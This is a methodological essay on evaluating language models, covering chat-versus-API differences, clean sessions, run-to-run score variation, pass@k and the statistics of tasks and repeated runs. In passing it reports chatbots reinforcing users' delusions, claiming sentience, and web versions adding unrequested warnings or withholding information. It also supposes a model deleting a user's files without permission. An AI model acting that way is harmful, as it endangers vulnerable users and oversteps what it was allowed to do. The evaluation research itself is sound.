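ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than through the chat product. The difference in negative behaviour is 5.3, or about 2.7 standard errors if the two sets of conversations are treated as independent, and the difference in positive behaviour is similarly clear. ChatGPT-5 behaved better through the API, but the difference in negative behaviour is well within what chance could produce, and the difference in positive behaviour could be chance too. The audit is therefore good evidence that the interface mattered for ChatGPT-4o, but weak evidence about ChatGPT-5. An evaluator who used only the API would have overestimated the improvement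 from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-5.

The grading was noisy. The two human graders' totals for each turn had a correlation of 0.52, and each human agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other human. The main results were the same whichever grader the team used, so grading noise is unlikely to explain the gap for ChatGPT-4o.

The design has more serious limits. It used only 14 scenarios per condition, with one conversation for each. Kimi K2 was instructed to let itself be led into delusional thinking, and nobody had checked its behaviour against real users. It also wrote each message in response to the last reply, so a small early difference between chat and API could grow over the conversation. The API requests went through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers. An intermediary like this can change the result, and one failed to pass on Epoch AI's effort setting. OpenAI presented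 the two API models as the ones used in ChatGPT, but it had also said that ChatGPT might move sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model. The API results for ChatGPT-5 were also the reverse of those from a test two months earlier.

Evidence on content moderation is less clear. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 statements about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and other sensitive subjects to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once on the web and once through the API, in one week of October 2025. Two of the researchers, working together, judged which reply in each pair was more moderated, for example because it held back information or added warnings. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the pairs separately. The table shows in how many of the 100 pairs the web reply was judged more moderated, and in how many the API reply was. In the rest, the judges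 saw no difference or reached no decision.

| Judge | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the web versions are consistently more restrictive. All three judges rated the web version as more restrictive more often than the API, but only Claude's counts are too lopsided to be chance. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 13 would occur nearly half the time if the web and the API were equally likely to be the more moderated. Claude also agreed with the researchers on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs, so the large gap it found may reflect how Claude judges moderation more than how ChatGPT behaves. The setups also differed slightly, because a sentence telling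 the model to act as an expert went into the hidden instructions on the API and into the user's message on the web.

Reply lengths are firmer evidence that the interfaces differ. ChatGPT's replies averaged 2,752 characters on the web and 1,389 through the API, while Gemini's were shorter on the web (1,746 against 2,333).

The chat product is not always milder than the API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires through both and found lower hostility scores through the API.

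### Free and paid plans

For *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) generated 1,320 health conversations on 5 March 2026 by asking three models two versions of a question on each of 11 topics, 20 times each. GPT-4o, which represented the old free tier, averaged 227 words per reply and scored 26.7 on the Flesch scale, where a higher score means easier reading. GPT-5.2-chat, which represented the model then used in ChatGPT, averaged 305 words and scored 41.8. GPT-5.2-thinking, which represented the paid tier, averaged 423 words and scored 42.8.

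Scherr also reports that the paid model's replies were less warm and showed more bias. The evidence for more bias is weak, because the scores came from a small automatic classifier that nobody had checked against human readers on these replies, and the choice of model explained only about 3–4% of the variation in the scores. Scherr states that no reply reached the reading level recommended for patients, a Flesch score of about 60 to 80, but the highest reported score, 70.2, is within that range.

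The larger problem is that the study didn't test the plans. Every reply came through the API, with instructions Scherr wrote and without ChatGPT's own instructions, routing or filters. GPT-4o had left the free plan three weeks earlier. It is also from an older generation than the other two models, so its short, difficult replies may reflect its age rather than its price. In the cleaner comparison, between the two GPT-5.2 models, the paid one wrote about 39% more words at almost the same reading level. To find out what subscribers get, an evaluator has to ask the same questions from an account on each plan during the same period.

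### Which interface to test

A chat product is the right thing to test when the question is about its users, such as whether a free account gives sound medical advice or whether an app protects teenagers. A company that plans to build its own software on a model should test through the API with its own instructions and tools, since the bare API has neither.

The API is usually better for comparing models or measuring a model's best performance, because the evaluator can fix the version, reasoning effort, tools and limits. But to help people choose between two chat subscriptions, the evaluator should compare the subscriptions themselves. A test of whether a model could help a criminal should cover both the API and the chat product, because the criminal can use whichever is more permissive.

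Chat products are slower to test than APIs. Wang and colleagues kept to 150 questions every three hours to respect the providers' limits, and at that rate three runs of a 100-task test take about six hours. Some providers' terms restrict automated use, and ChatGPT and Gemini blocked the automation that Lipphardt's team tried, so they entered their prompts by hand. A tester can reasonably compromise by running the full test through the API and a random subset of the tasks in the chat product. If the two agree on the subset, the API result is a more credible guide to the product, though a small subset can only rule out a large gap between them.

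### What a fresh session removes and leaves

A language model receives the whole conversation as input each time it replies. If an evaluator asks 100 questions in one conversation, the input for the last question includes the first 99 questions and the model's answers to them. An early mistake or a hint in an earlier question can therefore affect later answers. Using a fresh session for each attempt removes the earlier messages, so the attempts don't influence one another through the conversation, as the standard-error formula requires.

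Through an API, each request stands alone unless the developer sends earlier messages with it. In a chat product, much can survive the click on "new chat":

- **Account memory.** The product may draw on earlier conversations. Steel and colleagues found that memory was on by default in most of the products they tested, and that they often couldn't turn it off. They searched their transcripts for references to earlier chats and found none, but memory could affect a reply without leaving such a trace.
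- **Custom instructions.** A preference such as "keep answers short" applies to every new conversation on the account.
- **Location.** The user's country can affect search results and features. Meta AI's memory, for instance, is more restricted for European accounts than for Canadian ones.
- **Experiments.** Providers try out changes on some accounts or sessions without announcing them. Wang's team spread its runs over several accounts for each provider and found no significant differences between them, but it could not rule out hidden experiments.
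- **Cached state.** The browser keeps cookies and other site data. The provider may also keep caches that nobody outside can inspect.

For an agent that edits files, a new conversation doesn't undo the last attempt's changes either. The harness has to restore the files.

Even a clean session gives only one draw from the model's possible answers. If a model solves a task 30% of the time, an evaluator who tests it once has a 30% chance of recording a pass. In Steel's audit, evaluators made up to three attempts at each harmful request in each language and product, and in 27% of these groups some attempts succeeded and others failed. The model playing the user wrote new messages each time, so the products were not the only source of variation. Fresh sessions don't replace repeated attempts, but they make them more useful because each attempt adds separate evidence.

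### Behaviour that appears only in long conversations

If every session contains one question, the test can't detect behaviour that develops over many turns. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Declarations of romantic interest, and claims by the chatbot to be sentient, were much more common in longer conversations. This is a good reason to test long conversations, though it doesn't prove that length causes the behaviour. The users were selected because they reported harm, and such messages may also have kept them talking.

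The Princeton audit found differences that a short test would miss. In chat, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 were similar in the first few turns on escalation and on reinforcing delusions, but differed sharply in the second half of the conversation. They suggested outside help about equally often overall, but ChatGPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while ChatGPT-5 did so increasingly until near the end. ChatGPT-4o also initially differed between chat and the API on escalation and reinforcing delusions, but that gap had closed after about 15 turns.

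Each conversation should start in a fresh session and run as long as the research question requires. It counts as one attempt because its replies depend on each other, so 14 conversations of 20 turns provide 14 independent observations, not 280. A test of memory across conversations has to use the same account for several conversations and a new account for each repetition of the test.

### A procedure for a clean session

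The following steps for a chat product draw mainly on the methods of Wang and colleagues.

1. Create new accounts on the plan that the question concerns. Record the plan, the country and the visible settings.
2. Turn off memory, chat history and custom instructions, or use a temporary chat if the product has one. If the aim is to test the product as most people use it, leave the defaults on and use as many new accounts as possible.
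3. Decide whether web search should be on. Wang's team couldn't switch it off in Gemini, so they added a request not to search to every Gemini prompt, including those sent through the API.
4. Start each run in a new browser profile, on the same network.
5. Before every task, open a new conversation and select the model again.
6. Check that the prompt arrived as text. One product turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so the team's software typed them instead.
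7. Wait until the reply is complete, then save the whole page with the time and any model name that it shows.
8. If the page fails, start again in a new conversation and log the failure. Keep refusals as results, and do not retry them.
9. Delete the stored conversations before the next run.

Testing an API takes fewer steps than testing a chat product. The tester sends only the task's instructions and messages, restores any files, and saves the full response. Calling the provider directly avoids the uncertainty an intermediary adds.

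An evaluator using an API can confirm which model answered by comparing the identifier in each response with the one requested. In a chat product, the best evidence is usually the model name the product reports for each reply. The evaluator should save this name at every turn, because the model can change during a conversation. Asking the chatbot which model it is proves little, because its hidden instructions may specify the answer.

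A matching model name doesn't guarantee the same version. If the product reports several model names, the evaluator should publish the share of replies from each model and treat the overall score as a result for the product on that plan.

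## How much scores vary between identical runs

A second run will usually give a different score, even if an evaluator fixes every setting and starts each attempt in a fresh session. This difference is called run-to-run variation. In two studies that repeated whole benchmarks 10 to 23 times, the highest and lowest scores from identical runs were 2 to 19 points apart.

### Why identical runs differ

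Each token a model draws becomes part of the input for the next one, so one different draw changes the probabilities of all the tokens that follow. In a short factual answer, this may only affect the wording, but it may lead an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools) to open a different file.

Temperature zero removes the random draw, but rounding errors can still make runs differ. To calculate how likely each token is, a computer adds thousands of numbers and rounds as it goes, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order can depend on the hardware and on how the provider groups requests from different users, neither of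 which the evaluator controls. The errors are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the two runs then calculate every later token from different text.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) tested five models through APIs with settings that should give the same output every time. Over ten runs on eight tasks, accuracy varied by up to 15%, and no model was consistent on every task. The researchers suspect that the variation comes from how requests are grouped, but they did not test this.

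Tools can also behave differently from one run to the next. A web search may return new pages, and a command may exceed its time limit because the computer is busy. An evaluator can avoid some of this variation by giving the model saved copies of web pages instead of the live internet.

If the grader is a language model, it may score the same answer differently from run to run, for the same reasons that the tested model's answers vary.

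### Ten runs of 500 programming tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects in which automated tests check the model's changes. They used three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training in programming) and Devstral-2, a larger programming model. Each model ran in two harnesses, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature and at temperature zero. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

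Across combinations, the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The table gives each combination's average score, with the standard deviation in brackets. The standard deviation is the typical distance, in points, between a single run's score and the average.

| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
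| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The middle of this range is a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, at which two runs of the same configuration will differ by at least 2 points about 35% of the time and by at least 3 points about 16% of the time. A new model that scores 2 points higher than its predecessor when each is run once may therefore be no better. Scores vary more on smaller tests. With 100 tasks of the same kind instead of 500, the standard deviation would be √5 times as large, or 3.4 points.

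For a score of 34.4% on 500 tasks, the standard-error formula for a single run gives 2.1 points, more than the 1.5 points the team measured across runs. The formula also includes variation from the choice of tasks, which were the same in every run here.

Temperature zero did not reduce the standard deviation in any of the six pairs. The standard deviation was higher in four of them, though with ten runs each this could be chance. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, while Devstral-2's score barely changed. An evaluator who chooses temperature zero to get repeatable results may therefore test a weaker version of the model, and the results will still vary.

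The variation appeared both in the two Qwen-based models, which ran on the team's own computers, and in Devstral-2, which ran through Mistral's API, so it is not limited to one provider. However, all three models are well behind the leading models of December 2026, and a model that solves nearly every task every time would vary less.

### How two runs part

One task is to change Django, a code library for building websites, so that programmers can loop directly over the pages that its Paginator component makes from a long list. Bjarnason and colleagues compare two attempts at this task by Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, both at temperature zero.

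The first 93 tokens of the two attempts were identical. At token 94, one attempt continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code." The first attempt then assumed where the code was and searched a single file. It was the right file, but the attempt failed because it inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second attempt searched the whole directory, examined more of the code, found the right place and passed.

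It is hard to say how much the wording at token 94 mattered. The failed attempt was already in the right file, and it might have put the code in the right place if a later token had been different. Still, the example shows that two attempts with the same instructions and settings can reach opposite results after a trivial difference.

Runs usually diverged early. With DeepSWE in nano-agent, the median pair of runs diverged at the fifth token at the recommended temperature and at the 56th at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because early differences have more time to grow. This is plausible, but they didn't compare short and long tasks to test it.

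### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators call the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds pass@*k*, and the probability that all *k* succeed pass^*k*. Suppose a model makes *m* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a* (zero if *b* is larger than *a*), the estimates for that task are:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

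pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

The evaluator then averages each measure over all the tasks. If a model passes one task in 7 of 10 attempts, there are 252 ways to choose five of those attempts. Only three attempts failed, so every choice of five includes a success, and pass@5 is 100%. All five attempts succeeded in 21 of the 252 choices, so pass^5 is 8.3%. When *k* is 1, both measures equal the ordinary success rate, which is 70% here.

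DeepSWE in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. In a typical set of five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 15.5% every time (pass^5). It therefore failed 47% of tasks every time and had mixed results on 37%. If it had had a 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%, so its chances must have differed greatly between tasks. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2%, a pass^5 of 49.1% and mixed results on 27% of tasks.

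(The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance. That figure is actually the largest rise from one attempt to five. DeepSWE's pass@5 and pass^5 are 37.4 points apart.)

Two configurations with similar average scores can differ in pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts. Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym at temperature zero averaged 35.4% on a single attempt, one point above DeepSWE's 34.4%, but its pass@5 was about 60%, against DeepSWE's 53%. A programmer who can check several attempts would do better with Devstral-2, but would be unlikely to discover this from one run of each.

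### When the grader also varies

The widest spread comes from LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use a large collection of tools. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's 95 tasks 23 times with the same model, MiniMax-M2.7. Scores ranged from 57.9% (55 tasks) to 76.8% (73 tasks), with an average of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

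The benchmark's grader is a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. For each task, it reads the task description and lists the key points that a good solution should cover, then judges the agent's work against that list. Because it writes a new list in every run, it may apply stricter requirements to the same work in one run than in another. The final verdict can also change when the work is borderline.

The 23 runs do not show how much of the spread came from the grader, because the agent also produced new work each time. To separate the grader's variation from the agent's, an evaluator could save the agent's work from one run and have the grader mark it repeatedly, first with a fixed list of key points and then with new ones.

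The standard deviation of 5.4 points on LiveMCPBench is high even for a test with only 95 tasks. If the results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation for a score of 69.4% can't exceed 4.7 points, however erratic the agent and grader are. The excess is small enough to be chance. But the standard deviations for the programming runs were mostly well below their equivalent limits, so something, such as a tool that stopped working, may have affected many LiveMCPBench tasks in the same run.

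Two of the four authors work for CoreThink AI, and the paper promotes their own rival benchmark. This gives them a reason to stress LiveMCPBench's faults, though the range of scores is a simple count with little room for interpretation. They also report that the grader agreed with human experts on only 69% of the tasks. A grader can therefore be wrong as well as inconsistent, and averaging more runs helps only with the inconsistency.

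### Thirty runs of reasoning systems

*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each test 30 times on six kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and writing sonnets. It compared 12 models that answered directly and ten reasoning strategies that all used GPT-4.1 Nano. A reasoning strategy is a procedure for using a model, such as asking it to reason step by step or to explore several solutions and keep the best.

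They then estimated how often single runs would put two systems in the right order. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the top strategy outscored its nearest rival in 77% of comparisons. The top model, o4-mini, outscored Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88%, so running each model once would fail to show o4-mini ahead about one time in eight.

The team also tried to reduce the variation. Scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7, which agrees with the programming results. Clearer prompts and better software for reading the answers raised the average scores but left the spread unchanged. Higher reasoning effort used more tokens but did not reliably change the average or the spread.

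Some strategies have a model rate partial solutions and then continue with the most promising. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, researchers replaced these ratings with an exact check of whether a solution was still possible. Average scores rose and the spread narrowed, so errors in the ratings had been a source of variation. Most real tasks have no such check, but the result suggests that unreliable ratings within an agent can make its scores vary between runs even if the final marking is perfect.

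In the paper's analysis of individual answers, repetition accounts for only 1.2% of the variance in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models, but these percentages cover only shifts that raise or lower a whole run. About a quarter of the variance remained after the analysis had accounted for the system, the question, how well each system suits each question, and token use. This remainder is mostly the same system getting different results on the same question. These differences partly cancel out over many questions, so a benchmark score is much more stable than the result on any one task.

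### Consistency on easy questions

Strong models can be inconsistent on simple tasks too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every question six times. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. At least three out of four people had answered each original correctly.

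The table shows results for seven of the models. The last column is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly, four times each.

| Model | Effort | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | xhigh | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | xhigh | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | max | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
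| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | max | 83.6% | 89.4% | 76.3% | 41.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | xhigh | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | high | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The difference between pass@4 and pass^4 comes only from repeating the same questions. For GPT-6.2 Astra it is 0.4 points, so the model's four attempts at a question are nearly always all right or all wrong. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite it is 31 points. A single attempt per question would therefore be a fairly good guide to Astra's results on individual questions, but a poor one for Flash-Lite.

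The paper's main measure, the "Family Reliability Gap", is much larger, at 7.6 to 80.1 points. It is the difference between the chance that at least one answer in a family is correct and the chance that all 16 are. If a model always answered three of the questions correctly and always failed the fourth, its gap for that family would be 100 points, even though its results never changed between attempts. On average, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score on all 16 answers came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. The measure is useful to someone who needs a model to handle every version of a simple request, but it overstates how much identical runs differ.

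The failure rates are also higher than they would be on easy questions in general, because the team kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed at least once. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers at temperature zero, which the paper calls deterministic, although the marks could still vary slightly. In a check by another model, only 3% of the answers marked wrong looked possibly correct.

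Higher effort helped here, unlike in ReasonBENCH. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high increased its chance of getting all 16 answers right from 63.1% to 80.5%. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because that chance also rises when a model solves more of the questions without becoming more consistent.

### What one run can show

A single run of each system can be enough to detect a large difference. Devstral-2 scored 28.6 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym, about 19 times the standard deviation of a single run, so any one run in each harness would have shown the gap. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that one run of each system may be enough to detect a difference of about 10 points on their 500 tasks. On 100 tasks of the same kind, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of nearly 5 points, so a 10-point gap would be only slightly larger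 than chance could easily produce.

One run can also show that a model is capable of a behaviour in a given configuration. A single deletion of a user's files without permission is enough, if the log shows that the model gave the command. A run with no such deletion does not rule the behaviour out, because a model that does this in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of not doing it in a run of 100 tasks.

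A single failed attempt may be worth investigating whether or not it would happen again. In a customer-service test that Vaghasiya and colleagues checked, a user cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but failed because the grader required the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. Reading that one attempt exposed the grader's mistake. Running the task ten more times and looking only at the scores would have made the model seem consistently bad at it.

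A single run can't show how often a model succeeds, or shows any other behavior, on a given task, because with one attempt per task the observed rate is always 0% or 100%. If the model passes its only attempt, a 95% interval for its chance of passing that task runs from 2.5% to 100%. With three passes in five attempts, the interval still runs from about 15% to 95%. An evaluator who has run a test once can therefore report the average score, but shouldn't present the passed tasks as things the model can reliably do. On DeepSWE's figures, the model would pass fewer than half of those tasks five times in a row.

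## Deciding how many tasks and how many runs

An evaluator limited to 500 attempts could run 100 tasks five times each or 500 tasks once each. The better choice depends on whether the score should describe only the tasks in the test or also similar tasks.

### The variance of a score

Suppose a test has *N* tasks and the evaluator runs each one *R* times. The model's chance of success varies by task, perhaps 99% on one and 5% on another. Its pass rate on a task can differ from its overall average because the task is unusually easy or hard, or because the model was lucky or unlucky in those runs.

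The variance of the model's chances across tasks, σ_b², measures the between-task variation. For luck, if the model's chance on a task is *p*, a single attempt has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *R* independent attempts divides that by *R*. Let μ_w be the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks. Difficulty and luck are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and averaging over *N* independently chosen tasks divides the total by *N*:

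variance of the score = (σ_b² + μ_w / *R*) / *N*

The standard error is the square root of this. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this textbook result to language models.

With pass-or-fail marks, σ_b² and μ_w add up to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is now the average success rate, so for a single run the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

The formula treats the tasks as a sample from a larger population (the wider-population reading). On the fixed-task reading, the score describes only these tasks. A repeat of the test would use the same tasks, so differences in their difficulty add no uncertainty, and the variance is only μ_w / (*NR*).

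Take an invented model A that passes about 72% of 100 tasks, with σ_b² = 0.15 and μ_w = 0.05. Its standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Runs of the 100 tasks | Wider-population reading | Fixed-task reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 3.9 | 0 |

If the tasks are treated as a sample from a wider population, running each task five times instead of once takes five times as many attempts and reduces the standard error by only half a point. Using the same 500 attempts to run 500 different tasks once each would reduce it to 2.0 points.

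### Which reading to use

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions, where the examiner only wants to know whether the candidate can answer those questions. The fixed-task reading suits that case, and also a company that checks each new model on the same 100 customer requests to see whether anything has got worse. The claim that model A is good at programming needs the wider-population reading, because it covers tasks outside the test.

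That reading also has a weakness, because benchmark designers rarely draw their tasks at random from a defined population, and the standard error doesn't include the resulting bias. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### How much repetition helped in practice

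Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of variation for 16 models on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts, and LeetCode's automatic checker marked the answers.

On average, a model got the same result in all five attempts on 80% of the problems, which left little luck to average out. Even unlimited repetition would narrow the 95% interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. (Model A is close to the median, at 13%.)

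The team also ranked the models and compared each with the next one down. It could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs at the 95% level. Those 12 pairs differed by at most 5.5 points, and the other three by 6.9 to 8.3. These results treat the tasks as a sample from a wider population. Applying the fixed-task formula to the same published figures distinguishes the models in about nine of the 15 pairs.

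Repetition may help more on other tests, because Zhou's team used a temperature of 0.3, lower than in many evaluations, and each attempt was a single answer without tools. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10. Run-to-run variation made up about a third of the variance of a single attempt, so unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by about 19%. For DeepSWE in the R2E-Gym harness, the spread over ten runs implies that this share is about half, so unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by about 30%.

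### Nine runs for a 2-point gain

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend far more repetition. They calculate how many runs of each agent an evaluator needs to detect a given gain on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Their calculation allows a 5% chance of finding a difference between equally good agents and requires an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (the test's power):

runs per agent = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / Δ²

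Here *s* is the standard deviation of a single run's score and Δ is the gain, both in points. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The table covers the lowest, middle and highest values of *s* the team observed.

| Gain to detect | *s* = 0.7 | *s* = 1.5 | *s* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
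| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

This advice differs from Zhou's because it answers a different question. Bjarnason's *s* measures variation on the same 500 tasks, so the calculation uses the fixed-task reading, on which enough runs can detect any gain. On the wider-population reading, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty that more runs can't reduce. For DeepSWE in R2E-Gym, that choice contributes a standard error of about 1.5 points to the score. Thirty-six runs of each agent could therefore establish a 1-point gain on these 500 tasks without showing whether it extends to similar tasks.

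Model A's score has an *s* of 2.2 on its 100 tasks. If another model's score varies as much and the tasks are treated as fixed, the smallest detectable difference between the two is about 9 points with one run of each model, 4 points with five runs of each, and 2 points with twenty.

For the wider-population reading, Miller gives a formula for the number of tasks:

tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + μ_A / *R* + μ_B / *R*) / Δ²

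Δ is now a fraction, so 3 points is 0.03. μ_A and μ_B are the two models' values of μ_w, and ω² is the variance, across tasks, of the difference between the models' chances of success. Miller assumes no run-to-run variation, scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 for each model, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores. He concludes that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 tasks. However, he uses an ω² of 1/9, while his assumptions give 1/12, so the answer should be about 730.

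If the same tasks are hard for both models, ω² is small and run-to-run variation accounts for more of the remaining uncertainty. Repeated runs therefore help more in a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the models on each task, than in measuring one model's score. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging repeated attempts lowers the smallest statistically significant difference between typical models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

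### Why attempts can't simply be pooled

For model A, the correct standard error over five runs is 4.0 points on the wider-population reading and 1.0 point on the fixed-task reading. Treating the 500 attempts as independent results gives √(0.20 / 500), or 2.0 points, which is half the correct figure on the first reading and twice the correct figure on the second.

A standard error that treats every attempt as independent is too small for estimating performance on the wider population of tasks, because attempts at the same task resemble one another. If a model has failed a task four times, a fifth failure adds almost nothing to what the evaluator knows about other tasks. The same standard error is too large for estimating performance on only the tasks tested, because it counts differences in difficulty between tasks as chance, although those differences would be the same in every run.

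Zhou and colleagues found errors of the same size in their data. For the median model, the pooled interval was 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the 99 problems in the test. In simulations based on three of the models, the pooled "95%" interval contained the model's true average on the wider population of problems only 60% to 72% of the time.

To calculate the standard error for the wider population of tasks, the evaluator averages the attempts at each task, then divides the standard deviation of those *N* averages by √*N*. This works even with one run. The fixed-task standard error requires an estimate of μ_w, which takes at least two runs.

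### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the between-task share of the variance of a single attempt:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + μ_w)

For model A, the ICC is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. An ICC of 1 means that the model always gets the same result on a given task, and 0 means that it has the same chance of success on every task. If the tasks are treated as a sample from a wider population, unlimited repetition multiplies the single-run standard error by √ICC, which is 0.87 for model A. Pooling *R* runs of each task as if they were independent understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (*R* − 1) × ICC. With five runs and an ICC of 0.75, the factor is 4, so the calculated standard error is half its correct size.

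In Zhou's main comparison, the ICC ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, by Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, reports lower values for some agents. On GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, the ICC ranged from 0.30 to 0.77. The lowest value was for GPT-4o on the hardest questions. At that value, unlimited repetition could narrow the interval by about 45%.

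The ICC depends partly on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. An agent with a 95% chance of passing each task would have an ICC of 0, yet most users would consider it reliable. Mustahsan's team therefore goes too far in recommending the ICC as a measure of an agent's reliability and arguing that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises too.

### Estimating the quantities from a pilot

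A pilot of two or three runs can give rough estimates of μ_w and σ_b². With two runs, μ_w is half the share of tasks on which the runs disagree. Suppose model A passes 67 of 100 tasks in both runs, 10 in only one and 23 in neither. Its score is 72%, and μ_w is 0.10 / 2 = 0.05. The task averages (each 0, 0.5 or 1) have a variance of about 0.18. Some of this variance comes from luck in individual runs, so the evaluator subtracts μ_w / 2, leaving a σ_b² of about 0.15.

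With more runs, μ_w is the average over tasks of *q*(1 − *q*) × *R* / (*R* − 1), where *q* is the observed pass rate on a task. Subtracting μ_w / *R* from the variance of *q* across tasks gives σ_b².

These estimates are imprecise. Another pair of runs could easily disagree on 6 or 14 tasks instead of 10, which would put μ_w at 0.03 or 0.07. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the ICC from two runs on half of their problems, the estimate differed from the value on the other half by about 0.1 on average. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08, because most of the error came from the choice of problems.

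Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 32 runs or more because their estimates of the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks, kept falling as they added runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64. Their formula uses the variance of the task averages as the between-task variance, σ_b², without subtracting the part caused by chance variation between runs. This omission alone would produce a fall of roughly that size. With the subtraction, a small pilot is more useful than their figures suggest.

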